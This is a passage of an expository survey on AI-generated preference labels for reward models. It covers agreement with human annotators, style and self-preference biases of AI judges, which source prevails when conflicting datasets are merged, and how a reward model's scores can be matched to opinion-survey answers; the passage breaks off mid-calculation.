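None of the four aspects rated in UltraFeedback is safety. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 paper, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2's ranking matched the label in 73.0% of pairs, and ArmoRM's matched in 74.6%. ArmoRM's safety score matched only 45.2% of the labels, significantly below the 50% expected by chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the label encodes one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

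That is plausible, but 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, and Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety-related conversations, so most pairs may have little to do with safety. The paper also says Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained without UltraFeedback, but the model's training pool included Preference 700K, which contains UltraFeedback.

### How closely AI judges match people

Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would produce agreement 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual students in 59.7% of cases, while the students agreed with one another in about 56%. GPT-4 was also a more typical judge than any of the students. It agreed with the majority of the other three judges in 68.6% of cases, compared with 60.3% to 63.3% for the students.

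This is a good argument for AI labels. If a project can collect only one label per pair, a judge that usually lands near the majority may serve it better than one randomly chosen annotator. An AI judge can also apply the same rubric to 255,864 answers, which no single annotator could do. Anyone can read that rubric and object to it. Cui and colleagues add that AI labels should improve as the models do.

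In a better-known result, from a 2023 study called MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites this result but warns that it doesn't establish reliability for every domain or rubric. The result also excludes ties, which makes agreement easier.

Similar averages can hide large differences. On the 266 pairs where the students had a majority, Cui and colleagues compared how often each judge picked their own model over a rival:

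| Prompt set | GPT-4 | Students' majority |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

The averages differ by only 3 points because GPT-4 was less favorable than the students on one set and more favorable on the others. On reasoning tasks, an expert worked out which answers were correct, and the students' verdicts matched the expert's findings more closely than GPT-4's verdicts did.

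Newer AI judges also miss many of the answers that users dislike. *UXBench* (2026) compared AI verdicts with users' likes and dislikes of an assistant's answers. When Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 rated answers on a numerical scale, they identified between 42.6% and 59.4% of the disliked ones. With multi-part rubrics, including the one from HelpSteer2, they identified 20.0% to 42.4%. When "neutral" was an option, Claude models gave that label to 38.5% of the disliked answers. A choice between good and bad worked better, partly because it matched the form of the users' feedback.

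The human labels in such comparisons are also noisy and biased, so *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement with them as a noisy target instead of the truth. Still, random noise doesn't explain why the judges' errors tend toward leniency.

### Length, lists and flattery

Some AI judges respond to features that should be irrelevant. Cui and colleagues tested SteamSHP, an earlier model that reads two answers together and picks one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it picked the annotator's choice 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. Developers can cancel this bias by averaging over both orders, but they can't cancel a bias toward a particular style this way.

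To isolate the effect of style, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, created pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, then rewrote the result without the trait, so that both versions had gone through a rewriter. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. The team compared the human majority verdicts with those of three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models trained on the Skywork set.

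The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The AI judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half for people.

Some disagreement is normal even on ordinary pairs, but the errors here tended to favor responses with more of a given trait. On average, having more of a trait correlated at −0.12 with being chosen by humans and at +0.36 with being chosen by the reward model. In another study, *Judging the Judges* (2026), the style bias of AI judges ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, which could disadvantage models that use less markdown formatting.

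Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork set. When only one answer used list formatting, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models favored jargon much more strongly than that, so training appears to have amplified a slight preference in the data.

The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but most labels in the original Skywork release came from the reward model ArmoRM. Much of the bias toward lists and jargon may therefore come from ArmoRM. If so, a reward model trained on another model's labels can learn that model's biases even if no human annotator shares them.

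The team also tried to remove the biases by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had more of the unwanted trait. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by 4.7 for lists and 3.8 for flattery, two traits the reward models hadn't favored more than people did. RewardBench scores barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed both the bias and the improvement.

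### Does a judge favor its own answers?

GPT-4 rated its own answers in UltraFeedback, and the GPT models scored highest on all four aspects. Their answers may have been better, since most of the models in the pool were weaker. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists a 10–25% preference for a judge's own model family, but raw preference rates can't distinguish favoritism from better answers.

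In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior to a competing answer, and measured the probability that the judge chose its own anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competing answer, and measured the probability again. If the judge chooses the other model's bad answer just as often, it is probably guessing because it can't tell which answer is right. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

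Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries of CNN articles 49.2% of the time, but it voted for other models' inferior summaries 17.8 percentage points more often. Qwen2.5-72B still showed the bias on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

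The control may remove too much, though, because the substitute answer can come from a relative of the judge, such as a smaller Qwen model. If a judge favors the style of its whole family, subtracting its votes for a relative hides part of that effect. In preference data, favoring the family matters as much as favoring the judge's own answers, because related models often write the answers that a judge compares.

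### When the AI labeler sides with the reward model

In *SEAL* (2025), Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues examined 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. They used two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained with HH-RLHF and one without. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each answer for 19 features, and the team derived an AI preference from two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's agreement with the annotators from 57% to 74%, so it still contradicted them on 26% of pairs it had trained on. The table shows how often the AI labeler agreed with the annotators in each group:

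| Reward model's match with the annotator | Share of pairs | AI labeler agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Matched before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Matched only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never matched | 18% | 34% |

The AI labeler found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. The agreement rates must cover only the remaining 27%, because rates that high would be impossible across all pairs.

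When the reward model consistently disagreed with the annotator, the AI labeler usually agreed with the reward model. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators'. Annotator error would produce the same pattern, because selecting pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label picks out many mistaken labels, which any competent second judge would also reject. The study can't separate the two explanations, although the researchers checked pairs by hand and found that many contained responses that were hard to tell apart.

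### Mixing human and AI labels

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture with three sources of human preferences. UltraFeedback supplied 340,025 of the mixture's 749,702 pairs, or 45%. They tested both by their agreement with human labels:

| Test set | UltraFeedback only | With human sources | Source in the mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
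| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Adding human preferences raised average agreement from 66.8% to 71.0%, but nearly all of the gain came from sources that were also in the training mixture. It made no difference on WebGPT, the only test source not in the mixture. The reward model got better at predicting the groups whose preferences it was trained on, with no sign that it learned more about people in general, though one test set isn't much evidence.

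A developer can also choose which pairs people should label, rather than merge whole datasets. Miranda and colleagues did this in Hybrid Preferences (2024) with MultiPref, a dataset that has both human and AI labels for each pair. They trained a model to predict a reward model's performance from how the pairs were divided between human and AI labels, then used it to route pairs to people or to an AI judge. Reward models trained on the resulting mixtures scored higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels.

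Cui and colleagues judged success by agreement with people, whereas the router searches for the division of labels with the best predicted benchmark performance. A mixture can have the best predicted performance without matching any particular group of annotators more closely. The style experiment also showed that agreement with people can change while RewardBench scores stay flat.

### Who decides the labels in Skywork-Reward-V2?

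Skywork-Reward-V2 also combines human and AI judgment, on a far larger scale. In the first stage of its pipeline, Liu and colleagues gathered about a million pairs over eight rounds:

1. A language model describes each pair. It states the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer needs, and it drafts a guideline for judging the pair.
2. People check some of the pairs and correct the descriptions. These pairs form the "gold" set. Language models label other pairs, which form the "silver" set.
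3. The team trains a reward model on the silver set and tests it on the gold set.
4. For each gold pair, the system retrieves similar unverified pairs. It looks for up to eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, four if the model was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The system combines their repeated votes, and the next round begins.

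The second stage processes tens of millions more pairs without human labeling. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's existing label, even with only 51% confidence, the pair stays as it is. Otherwise, language models judge the pair, again with gold pairs as examples. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. A second filter keeps a pair if its original label agrees with the gold reward model and with either the language models or the other reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without new labels.

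The team's annotators checked only part of the first million pairs, so they saw at most about 4% of the 26 million in the final set. Most of the other labels came from whoever first built the pair, often with another language model, and were kept because newer models gave the same judgment. People influence these labels indirectly, through the gold examples and the gold reward model. The final label therefore reflects a match between the original source's preference and the output of models guided by a small group of annotators. Those annotators worked from guidelines that a language model had drafted.

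Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version on the roughly 14 million discarded pairs, with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped, and its benchmark scores improved further. Swapping probably corrects an error where an answer is objectively wrong, but on a matter of taste it can reverse a minority's real preference.

The team tested the human contribution in the first round by comparing average benchmark scores. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Human checking evidently mattered, but so did the way in which people worked:

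| What the annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The AI-written descriptions as well | 1.1 points |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 3.2 points |

Each group contained different pairs, and reward models trained on the groups before relabeling had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgment could be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared when annotators had guidelines and tools, including other language models. The benchmarks mostly test qualities such as correctness, safety and resistance to stylistic bias, so these gains don't measure how well the labels match what people would choose without such help.

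### Correcting AI labels with human ones

If an AI judge has a consistent bias, a small set of human labels can reveal it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use this to correct DPO training, and the same idea would work for a reward model's loss. The AI judge labels the human-labeled pairs as well, so that each of those pairs has both labels. Then

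corrected loss = average loss on AI-labeled pairs − weighted average of [loss with the AI label − loss with the human label] on human-labeled pairs

The second term estimates how much the AI's bias distorts the first.

For example, suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 72% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 other pairs, it picks the longer answer 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The estimated bias is 15 points, so the corrected rate is 57%. Merging the two sets of labels would give 71.8%, because the AI labels outnumber the human ones a hundred to one.

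The correction removes the bias, but 100,000 AI labels are still less informative than 100,000 human ones. If the AI judge and the people disagree on 25% of the 1,000 pairs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Using only the 1,000 human labels would give 1.6 points, so the AI labels add very little precision. They add much more when the judge agrees with people on nearly every pair. Xia and colleagues also describe a way to adjust the weight given to the human labels.

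The weights in the formula correct for differences in which models wrote the answers. If the models behind the AI-labeled set are twice as likely to produce each answer in a human-labeled pair as the models behind the human-labeled set, that pair counts four times. Calculating the weights requires knowing or estimating how likely each model was to write each answer, which is difficult when a mixture contains answers from dozens of unidentified models. Weighting also cannot make up for a kind of answer that is common in the AI-labeled set but missing from the human-labeled set.

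The analysis also assumes that both sets have the same distribution of prompts and that the human labels reflect the true probability that a person prefers one answer. DPO adds the Bradley-Terry assumption, which the paper's second method avoids by estimating preference probabilities directly. Both methods still need a few reliable labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a related problem, in which people can either compare two AI outputs or supply the correct answer at greater cost. Without a meaningful share of correct answers, its estimate doesn't converge on the truth, however many comparisons people make.

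In preference data, the "truth" is whatever the human annotators chose. Correcting UltraFeedback's labels with HH-RLHF would move them toward the choices of HH-RLHF's annotators, and using PRISM instead would move them toward the choices of different people. If those people disagree among themselves, the method recovers how their votes split, and the usual training loss then combines the votes as before. A developer also has to know which labels came from people, and many merged datasets don't record this. Some of the experiments by Xia and colleagues had no human labels, so they used a model's judgments as the truth.

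## Which source prevails when conflicting data are merged?

Most builders of open mixtures combine the files and train without correcting one source against another, so nobody decides in advance whose preference should win a conflict. Minimizing the training loss usually favors the preference that appears in more examples.

### Volume times consistency

Suppose two sources compare answers of type X with answers of type Y. In the firm source, 90% of labels favor X, while in the divided source, 60% favor Y. If each source contributes the same number of labels, (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65% of the merged labels favor X, and the best-fitting reward margin is log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 in favor of X. A model trained only on the firm source would have a margin of 2.20 for X, and one trained only on the divided source would have 0.41 for Y.

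What counts is how many more labels a source gives to its favorite than to the alternative. If a source supplies n labels and a share p of them go to its favorite, then

net votes = n × (2p − 1)

Every hundred labels from the firm source give X a net 80 votes, and every hundred from the divided source give Y a net 20. The votes therefore balance when the divided source supplies four times as many labels as the firm one, and Y is preferred overall only when the divided source supplies more than that.

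Like any vote share, this count does not measure how strongly each preference is held. It may also favor a single AI judge with a fixed rubric over a pool of people with different tastes. If the judge picks X 99% of the time, each of its labels has about five times the influence of a label from the divided source.

Removing apparent noise from the labels also changes the balance between sources. If the builder deletes the minority labels within each source, 90 labels for X and 60 for Y remain out of every 200, and X's share falls from 65% to 60%. If the builder instead replaces every label with its source's majority choice, the two sources tie. The more divided source originally favors Y by 20 labels. Deletion triples that margin to 60, and replacement raises it fivefold to 100.

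### Outvoting a minority

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes a controlled test of volume. GPT-4 played the annotators, following prompts that gave two groups of simulated users different preferences. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups and varied how many users came from each:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
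|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

The minority loses 21.6 points when the ratio goes from 1:1 to 2:1, but only another 6.8 when it goes from 2:1 to 10:1. Vote counting predicts this pattern, since two equally consistent groups tie at 1:1 and the larger one wins at any other ratio. Raising the ratio past 2:1 mostly widens margins that already favor the majority.

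The merged model is still more accurate for the minority than it would be if the groups disagreed about everything. In that case, a model that was right 71.6% of the time for one group would be right only 28.4% of the time for the other, assuming similar test pairs. The groups evidently share some preferences, which the model can learn from both.

The last column weights both groups equally, but a developer would more likely test on a random sample of the training mixture. Weighting the accuracies by each group's share gives 68.6% at 1:1 and 68.9% at 10:1, so the reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture looks slightly better, even though it picks the wrong answer for the minority more than half the time.

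The effect carried over to finished language models. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with these reward models, and GPT-4 compared its answers to 50 prompts before and after training, judging by the standards of the group that was the minority at 10:1. At 1:1, the trained model won 52–54% of comparisons across three pairs of groups. At 10:1, it won 45–46%, so training made its answers worse by the minority's standards.

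A minority preference can be overridden even when it is compatible with the majority's. In a smaller experiment with movie reviews, 80% of the labels rewarded positive sentiment and 20% rewarded brevity. The resulting GPT-2 model wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, although a review can be both.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on mixtures of human labels, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so only the ratio changed. Models trained entirely on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, which means the two sets of labels often reward opposite things.

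Between these extremes, the ratio mattered less for larger models. The researchers also kept the data fixed and multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by 10, which is like including each of those pairs ten times. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for a model with 52 billion parameters.

Bai and colleagues suggest that reward models may first classify a request as reasonable or harmful, then score the answer by the standard for that kind of request. A larger model would classify requests more accurately, so it would compromise less between the two sets of labels. If so, which source prevails depends on the model as well as the data.

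In a later test, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness half and one on both. They measured how often each preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two answers was more helpful:

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
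| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Neither half of the data fully prevailed. The merged model kept 81% of the accuracy that helpfulness labels add over harmlessness labels alone, and achieved 56% of the reduction in harmful choices that harmlessness labels alone would have brought. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the remaining harmful choices to the averaging that their Borda theorem describes, in which a harmful answer can get a higher combined score than a refusal because it is so much more "helpful".

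The uneven result could also arise if the model classifies each request to determine which standard to apply. The helpfulness test came from HH-RLHF, so its requests resembled the training data and were probably easy to classify. The safety test came from elsewhere, and a model that failed to classify a request as harmful would score the responses for helpfulness instead.

The two studies disagree about how accurately a model trained only on harmlessness data judges helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured 49.5% accuracy, which is close to chance, while Bai and colleagues found accuracy far below chance. Harmlessness labels would produce the first result if they were unrelated to helpfulness, and the second if they opposed it. The studies used different models and training sets, so each explanation may hold for its own setup.

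Merging data sources also doesn't always create a conflict. When Bai and colleagues combined HH-RLHF with comparisons of text summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Judging summaries and judging refusals rarely require opposite verdicts on similar text, so the two sources conflicted little. The number of pairs from each source matters most when the sources contain similar text.

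### What accuracy misses

An outvoted source still affects the score, because it shrinks the margins. Suppose a share p of labels favors one answer, and somebody swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a random fraction s of the records. The share becomes

p′ = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) × (1 − 2s)

Swapping 20% of the labels changes the totals just as much as replacing 20% of the dataset with a source that always takes the opposite side. If 90% of the labels favor one answer, swapping 10% of the labels lowers that share to 82% and the ideal margin from 2.20 to 1.52. Swapping 30% lowers the share to 66% and the margin to 0.66. The same answer stays ahead until half of the labels are swapped. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so in this idealized case it doesn't fall before that point.

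Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran this experiment on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. To halve the average margin, Wu had to swap 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma 2 (2 billion). Under the idealized formula, a 25% swap should always be enough, so Gemma's margins shrank less than the formula allows. The larger model may be more robust to bad labels, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

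DeBERTa's accuracy on unswapped test labels fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the training labels were swapped, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. But even at 10%, its verdicts differed from those of a model trained on the original labels in 11.3% of cases. Many of these changes must have corrected wrong answers, offsetting most of the new errors. Some verdicts might also have changed if the model had simply been retrained on the original labels.

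A test that compares predictions pair by pair detects the damage more easily. With 20% of labels swapped, this test detected the difference every time, but it requires a model trained on clean labels. A developer with a merged dataset has no such model and may disagree with colleagues about which labels are clean. HH-RLHF's original labels are also an imperfect baseline, since the 50 participants in another of Wu's experiments agreed with them only 56.1% of the time.

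Smaller margins matter when the scores are used to choose answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and graded the selections with the model trained on unswapped labels. Choosing the best of many answers raised this grade by 0.335 with the clean reward model and by almost nothing when half of the training labels were swapped. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

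Which labels conflict also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu argues that small-margin pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. The result is still surprising, because a wrong label on a large-margin pair produces a larger error in training. If the result holds more widely, a source that differs from the others only on small-margin pairs could do more damage than its size suggests.

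With exactly half of the labels swapped, the model still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. The labels were effectively random, so neither side should have prevailed and the scores should have carried no information about preferences. When sources cancel out, something else determines the ranking, possibly the base model.

### Marks of a source

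The vote count so far has assumed that a reward model can't detect the source of a label. The model isn't given the source's name, but the text often contains traces of the source that it can detect. These traces can stand in for preferences in two ways.

The prompt can reveal which source a comparison came from. Suppose the firm source's prompts are casual one-liners and the divided source's prompts are long and formal. A flexible enough reward model can learn a margin of 2.20 for X after casual prompts and 0.41 for Y after formal ones, instead of the compromise of 0.62 for X everywhere. Each source then prevails on its own prompts. But responses to a new user's prompt are scored by the preferences of whichever source's prompts it resembles, so answers to a hastily typed medical question may be judged by the standards of people who were making small talk.

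Large models can detect such differences between prompts. Bai and colleagues tried to separate HH-RLHF's harmful requests from its helpfulness prompts using only a model's internal activations. Given 10 harmful examples, their 52-billion-parameter model scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

Answers can carry marks too. If people usually prefer one chatbot's answers, a reward model can learn to recognize that chatbot's style and reward it, without learning what people liked about the content. A mark in one answer can decide the comparison by itself, unlike a mark in the prompt, which both answers share.

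*What do Reward Models Memorize?* examines this in PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, the researchers drew 25 training subsets and trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each. Every preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other 5. They always kept or removed all of a participant's pairs together, so a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from one pair and apply them to another that was supposed to be unseen. They then computed, for each pair,

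counterfactual memorization = average P(chosen over rejected) with the pair in training − the same average without it

For example, if the 20 models trained on a pair give the human choice a 95% chance on average, and the other 5 give it 40%, the score is the difference, 0.55. The 20 models got the pair right only because they had seen it. If both groups average 90%, the score is zero, because a model can predict the human choice from the rest of the data.

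The researchers then tested which properties of a pair predicted these scores. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of the 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models scored answers from some language models clearly higher than others, in a pattern that closely matched the participants' preferences. When a participant preferred an answer from a usually unpopular model, the reward model tended to get the pair wrong unless it had trained on that pair. A reward model can't learn this shortcut from Community Alignment, because a single language model wrote all the answers in that dataset. In a mixture of the two, the PRISM pairs would probably determine which chatbot's style scores higher, however many pairs came from Community Alignment.

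In Community Alignment, participant identity was the second-strongest predictor of memorization, after preference strength. Most of this effect came from participants with at most a secondary education, whose choices the models predicted poorly unless they had trained on them. The researchers found no difference in these participants' English proficiency or topics. They differed in when they joined, almost all of them in a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more people with less education.

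The paper concludes that the models memorized this trait of the users through their prompts and choices. But the five models that hadn't trained on a given participant's data had still trained on data from most of the others in the same wave. If the group shared a taste that the models could learn, it should have helped them predict the missing member's choices, and it didn't. The models may instead have memorized these participants' choices one by one. Either way, adding data from a new group didn't enable the reward model to predict what another member of that group would want.

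The models also had default preferences that the size of the sources doesn't explain. On unseen pairs, they favored longer answers and answers that complied with the request. When a refusal or a short answer was the preferred one, they learned this largely by memorizing individual pairs. A source that rewards length and compliance therefore has an advantage on new prompts, while a source that often prefers short answers or refusals may prevail only on the pairs it supplied.

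These are associations, and the paper doesn't claim that any of the properties caused the memorization. The estimates of how well a pair can be predicted without training on it also come from only five models. The researchers deliberately made three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one, so a model trained in the ordinary way would probably memorize less. A smaller rerun on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

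### The benchmark's favorites

Developers usually choose between data mixtures using benchmarks. Doing so can settle a conflict between sources before training begins, because the benchmark's labels also reflect the preferences of whoever provided them.

Comparing the raw scores of different reward models doesn't help much, because the level of a score means nothing by itself. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) reports that models trained on different preference sources gave visibly different distributions of rewards on the same data, but accuracy on shared tests is more informative.

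Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 open preference datasets, some of them already mixtures, and one on all the data combined. They evaluated each model on the same seven benchmarks. The table shows a selection, with scores on RewardBench, on a benchmark of human preferences called PPE HumanPref, and averaged over all seven:

| Training data | RewardBench | PPE HumanPref | Average of seven |
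|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 79.5 | 65.5 | 68.9 |
| OLMo 2 mixture (1B version) | 84.2 | 63.1 | 69.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| Preference 700K | 85.6 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 62.8 | 67.3 |
| Magpie Air | 87.8 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| LMArena, 55K release | 75.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| LMArena, 100K release | 74.5 | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming | 51.3 | 41.9 | 44.8 |

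A developer who trusts RewardBench would choose Infinity-Preference and rank LMArena near the bottom, but on PPE HumanPref the two LMArena sets rank first and second of 39. This would make sense if the people who labeled PPE HumanPref judge much as LMArena's visitors do. The large mixtures have the highest average scores across the seven benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues note that most preference benchmarks are labeled synthetically or automatically, so a high average may reflect agreement with other machines as much as with people.

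HH-RLHF's harmlessness data is the only source whose reward model scores below 50 on PPE HumanPref, which means the model contradicts the benchmark's human preferences more often than it matches them. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness-only models performed similarly on helpfulness. This doesn't make the labels bad, since the benchmark measures everyday preferences and the model has learned mainly to avoid harm.

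The combined model, whose training data included the LMArena votes, scored 65.5 on PPE HumanPref, 3.9 points below the model trained on LMArena's 100K release alone. Its scores on the seven benchmarks resemble those of the OLMo 2 mixtures much more than those of LMArena. The larger collections thus seem to have prevailed, as one would expect from the vote count, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

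Merging all the data didn't combine the strengths of each source either. On RewardBench, 25 of the 39 individual datasets beat the combined one. Liu and colleagues conclude that adding more pairs doesn't by itself improve a reward model. The better evidence for this is that so much extra data brought no gain. The half-point gap between the combined data and the best single dataset is too small to support the conclusion on its own, because similar subsets in their other experiments differed by up to 0.6 points.

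A small source can have a large effect where other data doesn't conflict with it. Two of the datasets are versions of one collection. Judging by their names, one has about 80,000 pairs, including safety data, and the other has about 78,000 without it. Training on the version with safety data gave a score 5.7 points higher on RewardBench, which tests safety, but only 0.4 points higher on PPE HumanPref. If the versions differ in nothing else, about 2,000 pairs produced most of the RewardBench gain, probably because few of the other pairs concerned safety.

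### Ratios and training order

The tests of mixing ratios cover a narrow range of conflicts. Bai and colleagues varied the mix of data collected under two labeling instructions within one company's dataset, and *MaxMin-RLHF* varied the mix of two groups simulated by GPT-4. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) includes smaller minorities, from 1% to 20%, but it compares methods that try to serve the minority separately, so it doesn't show how a single reward model trained on the merged data would treat one.

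*Olmo 3* (2025) describes ratio tests for an open language model trained with preference pairs. The developers held the total at 100,000 pairs and replaced half of their standard mixture with pairs from a single subject area. Extra code prompts lowered the model's scores on code benchmarks. These tests varied the subject of the prompts rather than the source of the labels, but they give reason to doubt that a larger share always means more influence.

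None of these experiments changes the proportion of human to AI labels. Hybrid Preferences did train on many different splits between the two, but it measured benchmark performance, not whose preferences won when people and the AI judge disagreed. None of the ratio tests varies the shares of two open datasets known to disagree, such as LMArena and HH-RLHF on refusals, while holding the total amount of data fixed. That experiment would most directly show which source prevails in the mixtures developers use.

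A study of music gives some idea of how human and AI labels compete. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, trained a small reward model to judge generated music, using about 110,000 pairs labeled by the AI model Qwen3-Omni. They then continued training on 6,647 examples with human labels. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with Qwen on 500 test pairs:

| Training | Agreement on musical quality | Agreement on following the prompt |
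|---|---|---|
| Qwen's labels | 80.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen's labels, then human labels | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen's labels plus 40,000 from Gemini | 65.2% | 67.3% |

The human labels made up only about 6% of the total, yet they moved the model far from its AI teacher, Qwen. Coming last probably helped, since no later training moved the model back toward Qwen. The AI labels were still useful, because a model trained on the human labels alone matched people's choices less often. A developer can give a small source far more influence than its share of the labels by training on the sources one after another instead of shuffling them together.

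Adding Gemini's labels had a similar effect before the model was trained on any human labels. They made up about a quarter of the enlarged set, so a simple majority count would have favored Qwen's preferences wherever the two judges were equally consistent and labeled similar pairs. But the model's agreement with Qwen fell by 15 points on musical quality and 12 on following the prompt. Gemini's labels may have been more consistent, or its pairs may have covered music that Qwen's didn't. After training on human labels, the final model was only slightly better for having also been trained on Gemini's labels.

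## Whose views does a finished reward model match?

The number of labels from each source and the order of training can help predict which source will prevail, but someone who downloads a finished reward model often knows neither. They can still use the model to score the possible answers to opinion polls on immigration, automation and family life, then compare those scores with the answers that thousands of people gave.

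### From scores to survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, adapted a method that researchers had developed for language models. Elle gives the reward model a survey question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer, then records the score. Once every choice has a score, the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of choice c = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all the choices)

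This is the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two choices, and with more it treats the reward model like a population in which more people choose some options than others.

One of the survey questions is whether robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Suppose a reward model gives the four possible answers scores of 1, 2, 1 and 0, and compare it with two groups whose answers are invented for this example:

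| | Definitely | Probably | Probably not | Definitely not | Match with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Model's share | 20% | 53% | 20% | 7% | |
| Nurses | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 0.81 |
| Drivers | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0.95 |

Because these choices have an order, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. To compute it, add up the differences between the running totals. For nurses the running totals are 10%, 40% and 80%, and for the model they are 20%, 73% and 93%, so the distance is 0.10 + 0.33 + 0.13 = 0.56 steps. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3 steps, which gives
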